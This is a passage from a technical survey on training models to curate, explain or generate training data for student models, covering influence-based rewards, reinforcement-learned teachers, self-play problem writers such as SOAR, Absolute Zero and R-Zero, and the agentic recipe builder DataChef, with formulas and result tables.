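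Here $p$ is the prompt, $C_0$ is the curator before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the curator can move from $C_0$. The loss falls as the helpful instruction becomes more probable relative to the harmful one, with each probability measured against its value under $C_0$. In the pairs Li and colleagues print, a request for a script about recycling had positive influence, while requests to explain artificial intelligence in 100 words and to translate one sentence into Spanish had negative influence.

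The trained curator wrote 10,000 examples for a new student. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred that student's answers to those of a student trained on the untrained curator's examples, adjusted for length. MT-Bench tests conversation, and GPT-4 Turbo scores the answers out of 10.

| Source of the 10,000 examples | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained curator | 50.0% | 6.49 |
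| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 5.92 |
| Curator trained on influence, one round | 54.9% | 6.90 |
| Curator trained on influence, two rounds | 56.8% | 7.09 |
| Curator trained on GPT-4o's quality scores, one round | 53.4% | 6.73 |
| Curator trained on the student's loss on each example, one round | 52.3% | 6.66 |

After two rounds, the small curator's examples were more useful to this student than GPT-4o's. But a curator trained only on a judge's quality scores, without any measurements on the student, achieved well over half of the first round's gain. Gains on tests with fixed answers were small. The student's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, rose from 62.4 with the untrained curator to 63.4 after two rounds.

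Influence worked here, although it had failed as a reward for RePro's rewriter. One likely reason is that RePro compared eight versions of the same page, while Li and colleagues compared different instructions and kept only pairs whose effects had opposite signs. When they instead trained the curator on the influence of different responses to the same instruction, the win rate reached only 51.6%. Differences between instructions seem easier to detect with a one-step measurement than differences in the wording of a response.

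Measuring influence and training the curator added 5.8 seconds of processing per example. A developer can reduce this time by measuring influence on a smaller model. A curator trained on influence measured on a 1.1-billion-parameter student also wrote better examples than the untrained curator for four students with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Explaining a known solution

For difficult mathematics, developers usually collect worked reasoning from a large model that was trained to solve problems. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) points out that this training rewards the large model for finding answers, not for explaining them. A small model trained the same way also learns nothing from problems it never solves. The paper's curator, called a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, receives both the question $q$ and its solution $s$, and writes only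 the explanation $t$ that connects them. The training data places the explanation between the question and the solution, so the student learns to reason before it answers.

The reward has two terms, both calculated from the probabilities of a student $\pi_S$ that does no training in the process. The solution term measures how probable the solution becomes once the student has the explanation:

$$r_{\text{sol}} = \operatorname*{avg}_k \log \pi_S(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k}) + \alpha \min_k \log \pi_S(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k}).$$

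The other term measures how natural the explanation is for a student that has only the question. At each token of the explanation, it compares the curator's probabilities for the next token with the student's:

$$D_k = \operatorname{KL}\big(C_\phi(\cdot \mid q, s, t_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid q, t_{<k})\big), \qquad r_{\text{KL}} = \operatorname*{avg}_k D_k + \alpha \max_k D_k.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. If the curator gives a token a probability of 1, the divergence is 0.7 when the student gives it a probability of one half, and 6.9 when the student gives it one in a thousand. The full reward is $r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda r_{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

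In the practice problem about a probe sinking through Lake Baikal at two metres a second, the solution is "821 seconds". The explanation "It is 821 seconds" scores very well on the solution term because it makes the solution almost certain. But the student has no reason to expect the number 821 in that explanation, so the divergence at that number is large. If the explanation first divides the depth of 1,642 metres by two, the student can easily predict 821.

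When Cetin and colleagues removed the divergence term, the curator learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it. Students trained on its output averaged 34.1 on three tests, down from 39.2 before this training. The minimum and maximum in the formulas have a tiny weight, but they stop the curator from hiding one inexplicable step in a long text, where it would barely change the average. Without them, the explanations became nearly twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's, and the students' average fell from 49.5 to 47.4.

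### A small curator against DeepSeek-R1

The curator started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained with GRPO for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. It wrote 64 explanations for each problem during training, then explained the same problems for new students. The main comparison was a Bespoke Labs dataset with the same questions and solutions. DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, had supplied the reasoning in that dataset, and another model had tidied it up. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

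| Source of the reasoning | 7B student, 1,000 examples | 7B student, 17,000 examples | 32B student, 1,000 examples | 32B student, 17,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tidied up | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| 7B curator, unedited | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

The curator's explanations were better in every column, including those for students more than four times the curator's size. The smallest lead, 1.8 points for the 32B student with all the examples, is fragile because each student answered every question only once, and more than half of that lead comes from one extra correct answer on the 30 AIME questions. With 1,000 examples, the leads are about five points or more. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7B student did slightly worse with the curator's explanations than with R1's (34.6 against 36.1).

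The small curator still depended on the large model. Before reinforcement learning, it trained briefly on reasoning from the Bespoke dataset, and the student that supplied its rewards had also trained on that data. The method shows that a small model can turn solutions into better training examples, but not that it could have produced the whole dataset alone.

Cetin and colleagues also used the reward to rank explanations that the curator wrote before any reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 for each problem and trained 16 students, one on the top-ranked explanations, one on the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and student performance exceeded 0.89. The top-ranked set produced 90% of the improvement that R1's reasoning gave, and roughly two thirds of the improvement from the fully trained curator. Sampling repeatedly and keeping the best explanation therefore gave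 much of the trained curator's benefit, although it requires generating and scoring 16 explanations to keep one.

A model trained to solve problems was a much worse teacher than the curator. Cetin and colleagues trained the same 7B model to give correct answers, used its reasoning to prepare a fresh copy, and then trained that copy to give correct answers too. The copy averaged 38.6, or 43.9 when GPT-4.1 mini cleaned up the reasoning first. After the same final training, a copy prepared with the curator's explanations averaged 50.5, and one prepared with R1's averaged 48.3.

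The curator also wrote explanations for 16,000 countdown puzzles with known solutions, although it had never trained on such puzzles. In a countdown puzzle, the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. A student trained by reinforcement learning on the puzzles themselves solved 50.8%, and a student trained on the curator's explanations did better. The 50.8% was a weak baseline, because a student from the earlier experiments solved 49.2% without any countdown training.

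According to Sakana AI, the company where Cetin and colleagues work, training the 32B student took less than a day on one machine, while training it by reinforcement learning would have taken months. This speedup depends on already having solutions to the problems, so a person or a larger model has to solve any unsolved ones first.

### Writing instructions for a larger writer

A curator can leave the writing of an example to another model. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a document and write a rubric, a list of requirements for a good question and answer about the document. A frozen 235-billion-parameter model then wrote the question and answer. This lets a developer use a writer that is too large to train or, like GPT-4.1, is available only through a company's interface.

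For each document, the curator wrote five rubrics, which GRPO compared using the reward

$$r = v I - 0.1\,(1 - v),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the question and answer pass simple checks of format, triviality and safety, and 0 otherwise. $I$ is a gradient-based estimate, adapted to the Adam optimizer, of the example's influence on the student's loss on a set of reference questions. The student, an 8-billion-parameter base model, trains briefly beforehand but takes no step on the example itself.

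The rubrics became longer-ranging and more specific with training. One, for a text on medieval hospitals, suggests asking how the hospital of Sta Maria Nuova grew from a hospice into a medical institution. But another rubric for the same text mistakenly tells the writer to avoid material unrelated to "organizational political games", which the text does not discuss. The reward penalizes such a mistake only if the resulting example fails the checks or passes them with lower influence.

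The most informative experiment changed only the feedback used to train the curator and select examples. The table shows the average of the accuracies that Fan, Chen and colleagues report on six medical tests.

| Feedback | All six tests | Without MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Similarity to educational web pages | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| A model's quality ratings | 48.5 | 47.1 |
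| Combined score for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness | 50.1 | 49.7 |
| Influence | 53.4 | 52.3 |

The second column, which leaves out MedQA, is the fairer comparison. MedQA is a medical exam benchmark, and its official test questions were the reference questions for influence. The student never trained on them, but the curator learned to write examples that helped the student answer them, so MedQA can't also serve as an independent test. Influence still leads without MedQA, and quality scores account for a large part of the gain, as they did in Montessori-Instruct.

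Fan, Chen and colleagues also rebuilt Montessori-Instruct with the same 30-billion-parameter writer they used for their own method, Optimsyn. On the same six tests, students averaged 45.1 after one round of Montessori-Instruct, 48.3 after two, and 50.2 with Optimsyn. Optimsyn's lead over two rounds of Montessori-Instruct is modest, and developers seldom tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own.

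The reference set had to be reasonably large. With 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions instead of all 1,273, the average over the six tests was only 46.7, but 800 questions were enough to match the full set. Training the curator was also noisy, because two examples written from the same rubric can differ and the curator's reward therefore depends partly on chance in the writer's output. Writing more rubrics per document made the rewards steadier and the final students better.

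### Continuing the student's own reasoning

In all these methods, the student imitates finished text. When it later solves a problem alone, one early mistake can lead it into reasoning unlike anything in its training data. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the solution while a stronger model scores every token. A token $y_k$ gets the advantage

$$A_k = \log T(y_k \mid q, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_S(y_k \mid q, y_{<k}),$$

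where $T$ is the stronger model. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the stronger model gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and the token becomes less probable. The student thus imitates the stronger model's choices at the points that its own reasoning reaches.

The scores are only useful if the stronger model can interpret an unfinished and possibly mistaken solution. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter curator directly for this. They cut off solutions by Qwen3-1.7B at various points and had the curator continue them, without letting it delete anything. The curator received a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if not. After 128 GRPO steps on 2,048 problems, they froze the curator and used it to train the student.

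During the student's training, the curator also sometimes took over the writing for a short stretch. It did so when its most probable next token was one that signals a second look at the reasoning and none of the student's five most probable tokens was. The student then trained on the combined text. Ma and colleagues compared their curator with the original 4B model and with a copy trained to solve problems from the beginning. The scores are average accuracies on eight mathematics tests.

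| Curator | Its accuracy from scratch | Its accuracy from the student's partial solutions | Student, no handoffs | Student, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 39.96 | 45.33 |
| Trained to solve from scratch | 61.60 | 54.15 | 39.37 | 45.35 |
| Trained to continue | 60.20 | 56.70 | 41.26 | 47.65 |

Training the curator to solve problems made it almost four points more accurate but did not improve its students. Training it to continue partial solutions instead made it a slightly weaker solver than the version trained to solve problems, but improved the student by about two points, with or without handoffs. Ma and colleagues repeated the student's training with three random seeds, and the curator trained to continue solutions gave better results each time. The handoffs themselves improved the student more, by between five and six and a half points. The same curator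 also helped Qwen3-0.6B, whose partial solutions it had never trained on. That model averaged 30.80 with this curator, compared with 29.64 with the best competing method.

### What the rewards can miss

In this last method, the student supplies the openings, but the reward depends only on the curator's answer, not on what the student learns. A continuation that reaches the right answer by a step the student could not reproduce would still receive a reward of 1. Cetin and colleagues' divergence term is designed to catch such steps, but it requires the student's probabilities for every token.

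*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another reward that needs no student training, this time to train a model to write questions for on-policy distillation. The reward is high where the stronger model's predictions differ from the student's but still favour tokens that are plausible under the student's own predictions. Over six mathematics tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 46.2 with the trained writer's questions and 41.1 with the untrained writer's. Sun and colleagues call the reward a surrogate and do not treat it as an estimate of improvement. The reward also grows with the length of the student's response, and without a penalty for repetition the writer could end up producing one narrow type of question.

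| Method | Computation on the student for each reward | What the reward can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Montessori-Instruct | One training step, then a test on reference data | Effects that appear only after longer training |
| Optimsyn | Gradients, but no training step | The same, plus errors in the estimate |
| Reinforcement-Learned Teachers | A forward pass over the explanation and solution | Whether training on the explanation helps with other problems |
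| Ma and colleagues' curator | None, once the partial solutions exist | Whether the student can learn the continuation |
| Ask to Distill | The student writes one response, which both models score | Whether the disagreement concerns anything useful |

A forward pass takes little compute because it calculates probabilities without changing any weights. But a text can make an answer probable without teaching anything, as happened with the curator that repeated solutions. Training students on that curator's output immediately exposed the failure. *RoDeL* (2026) includes such a check in every reward by training a separate add-on on each set of answers and then testing the student with it.

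The published correlations don't show which shortcut is most accurate. The 0.89 correlation for Reinforcement-Learned Teachers comes from 16 datasets deliberately sorted from best to worst. Optimsyn used random subsets of its examples, which differ much less from one another, and influence explained a little over half of the variation in the students' accuracy. Neither paper tested the other's reward on its own data.

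Like MATES, most of these methods score examples one at a time, so they can overvalue near-copies. Li and colleagues removed instructions that resembled each other too closely, and Sun and colleagues reduced the reward for questions similar to others in the batch. Even so, adding more generated examples eventually stops helping. Optimsyn's 8-billion-parameter student improved until the training set reached about 25,000 to 30,000 examples, then levelled off or got slightly worse at 40,000, while a 14-billion-parameter student was still improving on most tests.

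## How does a model learn to write practice problems for a student?

A student can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and the curator supplies only a question and an answer to check them against. But the student has to succeed some of the time, because it learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong. A student that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have a correct solution in only about 3% of groups of 32.

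Choosing from existing problems doesn't help if they are all too hard for the student. A curator that writes new problems can supply easier ones, but it needs a reward that favors useful problems. This can be a grounded reward, based on whether students improve on the hard problems after practice, or a proxy reward for writing problems that the student solves only some of the time.

### Practice for problems the student never solves

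Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, took the first approach with a method called SOAR. The curator and the student both started as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. To find problems the student couldn't learn from directly, the researchers sampled 128 solutions to each problem in three collections of competition mathematics and kept the problems with no correct solution. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, and they set aside half of each for testing. They ran SOAR separately on MATH and HARP, and used OlympiadBench to test whether the results carried over.

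One round works as follows:

1. The curator receives a short prompt that lists topics such as algebra and geometry and asks for an original problem with its answer. It writes 256 problems, which the algorithm divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the student practise on it for 10 updates of reinforcement learning.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The reward for a set $X$ is the average gain in accuracy over the student before practice:

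$$R(X) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big[\operatorname{Acc}(\theta'_{X,j}) - \operatorname{Acc}(\theta)\big].$$

4. Every problem in a set gets that set's reward, and the curator learns through RLOO. This relative of GRPO subtracts the average reward of the other sets but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small chance differences stay small.
5. The next round starts again from the original student, unless the recent rewards justify a promotion.

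When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the students trained on the best set is promoted to be the new starting point, which later sets have to improve on. One problem out of 64 is worth 1.6 points, so the threshold is less than one extra correct answer per student. Such a small gain is detectable only because the average covers 48 students. In a HARP run that Sundaram and colleagues plot, the reward dropped after each promotion, then recovered as the curator found problems that suited the better student.

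The curator never sees the hard problems. Its prompt contains no example problems, because in early trials the curator often copied them. No run had more than four promotions, and the sets that led to the promotions contained 128 to 256 problems in total.

### Results of SOAR

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on these problems together with the hard training problems. The table shows pass@32, the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

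| Student's training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems only, four times the samples | 12.4 | not tested | not tested |
| With SOAR's problems from the MATH run | 18.9 | not tested | 10.6 |
| With SOAR's problems from the HARP run | not tested | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| With 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
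| With 6,750 real MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

SOAR's problems added 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 points (before rounding) on HARP. These gains are 75% and 50% of what the 6,750 real problems added. SOAR's problems also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to calculate the rewards.

Sampling four times as many solutions to the hard MATH problems added only 2.8 points, though this control still used much less compute than SOAR. An ordinary student run took about 96 GPU-hours, while a SOAR run took roughly 1,500 to 1,900. Training on the hard problems for longer did not help, because test performance eventually fell.

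The students remained weak. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP. Pass@32 on MATH also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Still, the practice had a lasting effect on MATH, where students kept improving after they switched from SOAR's problems to the hard ones.

The trained curator learned to write useful practice problems, but it was no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems that the practice was meant to prepare students for. The original model could already write useful problems, and some students trained on them did about as well as those trained on the finished curator's problems. SOAR mainly made the model write good problem sets more consistently.

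### Useful problems with wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 64.6% of the problems that led to promotions to be well posed, but only 32.8% to have correct answers. One sound problem asks for the area of a path one metre wide around a garden of 15 by 8 metres (50 square metres). An ill-posed one gives a formula for $f(x)$ and asks for the value of $x$ without enough information to find it.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a student is stuck, a problem's structure and content matter more than whether its answer is correct. Their main evidence is that a curator rewarded for difficulty wrote correct answers 55.5% of the time, yet its problems helped less. But that curator's problems were also much more alike, which may explain why they helped less. They did not correct the wrong answers and train again, which would have tested the claim directly.

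Wrong answer keys may do less harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where the student learns to copy the mistake. In reinforcement learning, usually none of the student's solutions match a wrong key, so they all get nearly the same reward and the problem has little effect. A wrong key does harm if it matches a mistake the student often makes, because training then reinforces that mistake.

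It is also unclear how closely easier problems need to be related to the hard ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared chains of easy, medium and hard programming problems, each derived from another in the chain, with unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The chains helped modestly when an 8-billion-parameter student trained on one level after another, but overall the differences were marginal. Much of the benefit of easier problems may come from the student sometimes being able to solve them, whether or not they resemble the hard ones.

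### Rewarding difficulty

The second kind of reward is based on this idea. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number, the input is [4, 1, 3] and the output is 3. The model might have to predict the output, find any input that produces 3, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

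Python runs each program and supplies the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model's own reasoning. If $\bar{p}$ is the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, the reward for writing it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \bar{p} & \text{if } 0 < \bar{p} < 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward for puzzles that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one it solves in half of them.

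The method worked well without any collected problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average over coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-collected problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics (from 23.9 to 39.1), although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an established method that uses collected problems. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues considered a safety concern.

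Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used difficulty for mathematics problems, where no program supplies the answer. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share $s$ of the attempts gives that answer, the challenger's reward is

$$r = \min(s,\, 1-s) - \lambda P,$$

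where $P$ is a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch. The first term is highest when half the attempts agree. The challenger and the solver take turns training, each while the other stays fixed.

The project page for *R-Zero* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 48.1 on mathematics tests after one round and to 49.1 after three. The model reached 44.4 when trained on questions from an untrained challenger. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 49.2 to 53.4 and then 54.7, compared with 51.9 with the untrained challenger. Training the challenger therefore helped. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose.

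The method's weak point is its answer key, because the majority answer is sometimes wrong. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round, and that the share declined as the questions got harder. The reward also can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one, since both can split the solver's answers.

### How problem writers become repetitive

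R-Zero's gains usually level off or reverse after about three rounds. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the repetition penalty kept falling during training even as the questions became more repetitive. The penalty compares each question only with others in the same batch, so the challenger can go back to questions that earned high rewards in earlier rounds. It also compares only the wording, so it can treat a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels, even though the same equations solve both.

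They addressed this by keeping a record of earlier questions and comparing methods of solution. A coding model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and a second model measures how similar the programs are. The challenger loses reward if a question is too close to the most similar earlier question or to the record as a whole. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set. With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 50.7 on the mathematics tests after three rounds and 52.6 after five.

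Other groups have changed what the writer sees or how its questions are rewarded. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a few human-written examples, and with them an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 3.0 points higher in mathematics than it did with R-Zero. *D²Evo* (2026) has the writer work from real problems of medium difficulty so that its questions don't become trivial or unsolvable. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. Autodata, the subject of the next section, looks for problems that a strong solver handles better than a weak one.

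Learning to write good practice problems is harder outside mathematics and code. In medicine, *CasePlay* (2026) found that question writers kept returning to a few facts in their source documents, and that questions answered correctly half the time could still be badly constructed or require only shallow reasoning. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, attributes the loss of variety to models drawing on their own most probable outputs with nothing external to correct them, which leads them to favor tidy, familiar tasks over rare ones such as subtle metaphors. Difficulty is also hard to define without a reliable success rate. *J-Zero* (2026) addresses this by training a judge alongside the challenger and the solver.

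### Measured progress against difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training curators with SOAR's procedure, replacing its reward with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. Each trained curator then wrote 128 problems for new students. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct concepts a set of problems contains.

| Curator | Vendi score | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@32 | OlympiadBench pass@32 |
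|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.91 | not tabulated | not tabulated | not tabulated |
| Rewarded for difficulty | 10.82 | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Rewarded for progress on MATH | 31.99 | 19.1 | not tested | 9.0 |
| Rewarded for progress on HARP | 34.66 | not tested | 11.2 | 11.1 |

Rewarding progress preserved most of the original variety, while rewarding difficulty removed more than two thirds of it. SOAR's reward probably preserves variety because it applies to a whole set of problems, and 64 versions of one problem are unlikely to teach a student as much as 64 different ones. A difficulty reward scores each problem separately, so the tenth copy of a suitable problem can score as high as the first.

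The comparison is less decisive for the students. There were only three difficulty-rewarded curators, and one of them wrote problems that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections, which lowered the group's averages. Some of the others wrote very effective sets. On OlympiadBench, the curator trained for progress on MATH did no better than the difficulty-rewarded ones.

The control, Sundaram and colleagues' difficulty-rewarded curators, also lacked the protections in Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Absolute Zero shows the writer some of its past puzzles and asks for a different one, and Python computes the answers. R-Zero penalizes repeated wording. In the control, every problem in a set received the set's average reward, which discarded information about which problems were suitable. The experiment shows the effect of rewarding difficulty alone, but not how the complete methods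 would do on problems that the student never solves.

The difficulty methods have worked in more settings than SOAR. They raised scores on many standard tests, with students of up to 14 billion parameters, while SOAR has improved one 3-billion-parameter model on problems chosen because they were too hard for it. Scoring a problem's difficulty takes only a batch of attempted solutions, but SOAR trains 16 students in each round, or 3,200 over 200 rounds. That much computation is easiest to justify when ordinary training has stalled and no suitable easier problems exist. In SOAR's tests, training students on 128 real MATH problems worked better than training them on problems from its MATH curator, and about as well as using problems from its HARP curator.

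### Questions that need no answer

If a stronger model is available to score every token of the student's solutions, as in on-policy distillation, the curator doesn't have to supply an answer at all. Ask to Distill, the question writer introduced in the previous section, scores a question by the disagreement it brings out between the two models. The student writes one response, and position $t$ in it receives the score

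$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_t.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the divergence between the two models' predictions over their most probable tokens, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale. The factor $\omega_t$ is the total probability that the stronger model gives to the student's leading candidates. For example, the student might give 80% to "add" and 20% to "multiply". If the stronger model gives them 30% and 70%, $\delta_t$ is about 0.58 and $\omega_t$ is 1, so the student can learn to prefer "multiply". If the stronger model instead gives 90% to a word outside those candidates, $\omega_t$ is at most 0.1 and the position gets little weight, because the training method adjusts only the student's leading candidates.

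The algorithm adds up these scores and discounts long responses. Both models stay frozen while the writer trains. Sun and colleagues compared the resulting questions with those from other sources by running the same distillation procedure on each set. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Source of questions | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
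| Student before distillation | 25.7 | 38.8 | 58.1 |
| Untrained writer | 41.1 | 48.2 | 60.8 |
| R-Zero's method | 42.3 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Real questions | 43.0 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
| Ask to Distill | 46.2 | 51.6 | 64.5 |

Questions that R-Zero's method selected for difficulty helped slightly less than real ones, while Ask to Distill's questions helped more. The test favors Ask to Distill, because R-Zero's challenger learns to write problems for a different kind of training, in which answers are marked right or wrong.

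Sun and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts learning. They gave a student a single update on each of 1,500 real questions, always from the same starting point, and measured how much closer its predictions moved to the stronger model's on other questions. The rank correlation between the score and this movement was 0.75, or 0.40 after they accounted for response length, the student's success rate and its uncertainty. Disagreement alone predicted the movement almost as well, with a correlation of 0.73. Students trained on higher-scoring questions were generally more accurate, but those trained on the top fifth of questions did no better than those trained on the next fifth.

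The gains soon level off. In a programming experiment, one cycle of writing questions and distilling raised the student's average score from 29.0 to 40.5, and two more cycles raised it only to 41.0. A stronger model wasn't always a better source of feedback. In the main programming tests, the same 4-billion-parameter student reached 39.6 with feedback from another 4-billion-parameter model and 35.7 with feedback from a 30-billion-parameter one.

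### Altering problems as equations

*Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses wrong answers and repetition by representing existing problems as equations and changing those. GPT-5-mini first turns a word problem into code for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It then changes the code, SymPy solves the new equations, and GPT-5-mini writes a new word problem to fit them.

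The problem about a probe sinking through Lake Baikal becomes $2t = 1642$, with the solution $t = 821$. A harder version might have the probe sink at two metres a second for the first 442 metres and at 1.5 for the remaining 1,200:

$$t = \frac{442}{2} + \frac{1200}{1.5} = 221 + 800 = 1021.$$

Nothing in these equations mentions a lake, so the new story could be about a lorry or a pump.

In this method, only the curator's prompt changes, not its weights. The prompt starts as "Modify this program". The student attempts a batch of new problems, and a language model comments on whether the problems were hard enough to make the student fail while staying clear and reasonably short. TextGrad, a method for improving prompts through written feedback, then revises the prompt. After a few rounds, the prompts included instructions to make changes such as adding fractions and extra steps.

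Yeo and colleagues altered each of 1,500 school mathematics problems in four ways, then used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 students on the originals and the new versions. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Training problems | 1.5B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 59.4 |
| Originals only | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Altered as text, simple prompt | 53.3 | 63.4 |
| Altered as text, learned prompt | 52.6 | 62.6 |
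| Altered as equations, simple prompt | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| Altered as equations, learned prompt | 54.7 | 64.4 |

Learning the prompt helped only with alterations to equations, where the learned prompt beat the simple text prompt by about one point. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, the 3-billion-parameter student did slightly better with the learned text prompt. Altering equations rather than text had a much clearer effect on variety. The average distance between ten versions of the same problem was 0.37 with equations and 0.07 with text, on a scale where identical texts score 0. Versions altered as text tended to keep the original characters and objects.

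SymPy guarantees a correct solution to the equations, but the story may not match them. Yeo and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini check the finished problems, and the two approaches produced similar shares of valid ones. Replacing the faulty problems raised scores by 1 to 1.5 points with the full dataset but lowered them with only about 100 originals, apparently because losing variety did more harm than the errors. Because GPT-5-mini writes, alters and checks the problems, Yeo and colleagues warn that its abilities may limit how much the student can improve. The approach also works only for problems that can be written as equations, which excludes most questions with ambiguous language or unstated assumptions.

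## Can an agent design a whole training dataset?

A developer who builds a training dataset decides which sources to use, what to filter out, how to reformat the rest, which examples a model should write, and how much of each kind to include. These decisions form a data recipe. The domain-mixing agent described earlier controlled only the proportions, and SOAR's curator wrote only small sets of problems. Several groups have now handed over much more of the recipe, usually to an agent. Here, an agent is a language model that carries out a long task step by step with tools such as a command line and web search.

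### A recipe written as a program

*DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write recipes as Python programs. The model receives samples from up to 15 public datasets and a description of the target benchmark. It writes a plan, then a program that turns the datasets into training examples. One program, for a climate science benchmark, loaded answers from an earth science forum and had a language model convert them into multiple-choice questions. It also searched a general science dataset for items with keywords such as "climate" and "ocean".

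Training a student on every recipe would have taken too long, so Chen and colleagues used a proxy reward. GPT-OSS-120B grades about 100 of the resulting examples. An example gets $s = 1$ if it passes every check, 0.4 if it is sound but doesn't suit the target task, and 0 if it is incomplete, wrongly formatted or incorrect. The recipe's reward is the average,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i),$$

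or a penalty if the program fails. GRPO then compares eight recipes for the same task.

To test whether the grade predicts learning, Chen and colleagues built 8 to 12 datasets for each of six held-out tasks and trained a student on each dataset. The correlation between the grade and the student's benchmark score averaged 0.59, ranging from 0.34 for finance to 0.83 for Chinese idioms. The best of four existing measures averaged 0.42. A correlation of 0.59 means the grade accounts for about a third of the variation in scores. With so few datasets per task, only two of the six correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. These datasets also came straight from existing sources, and the grade may predict less well for recipes from a model trained to raise it, especially since a hundred near-copies of one correct example would get full marks.

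The table shows how well the recipes worked for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on up to 10,000 examples. A score of 100 corresponds to the best single dataset, cleaned by hand. Each model's result comes from one working recipe drawn at random, except in the last row.

| Source of the training data | Three tasks in familiar domains | Three tasks in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Average single dataset, cleaned by hand | 63.9 | 65.1 |
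| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | 45.5 |
| Two larger open models, one planning and one coding | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2 | 76.6 |
| DataChef | 89.3 | 75.4 |
| DataChef, recipe picked by an expert | 130.3 | 92.2 |

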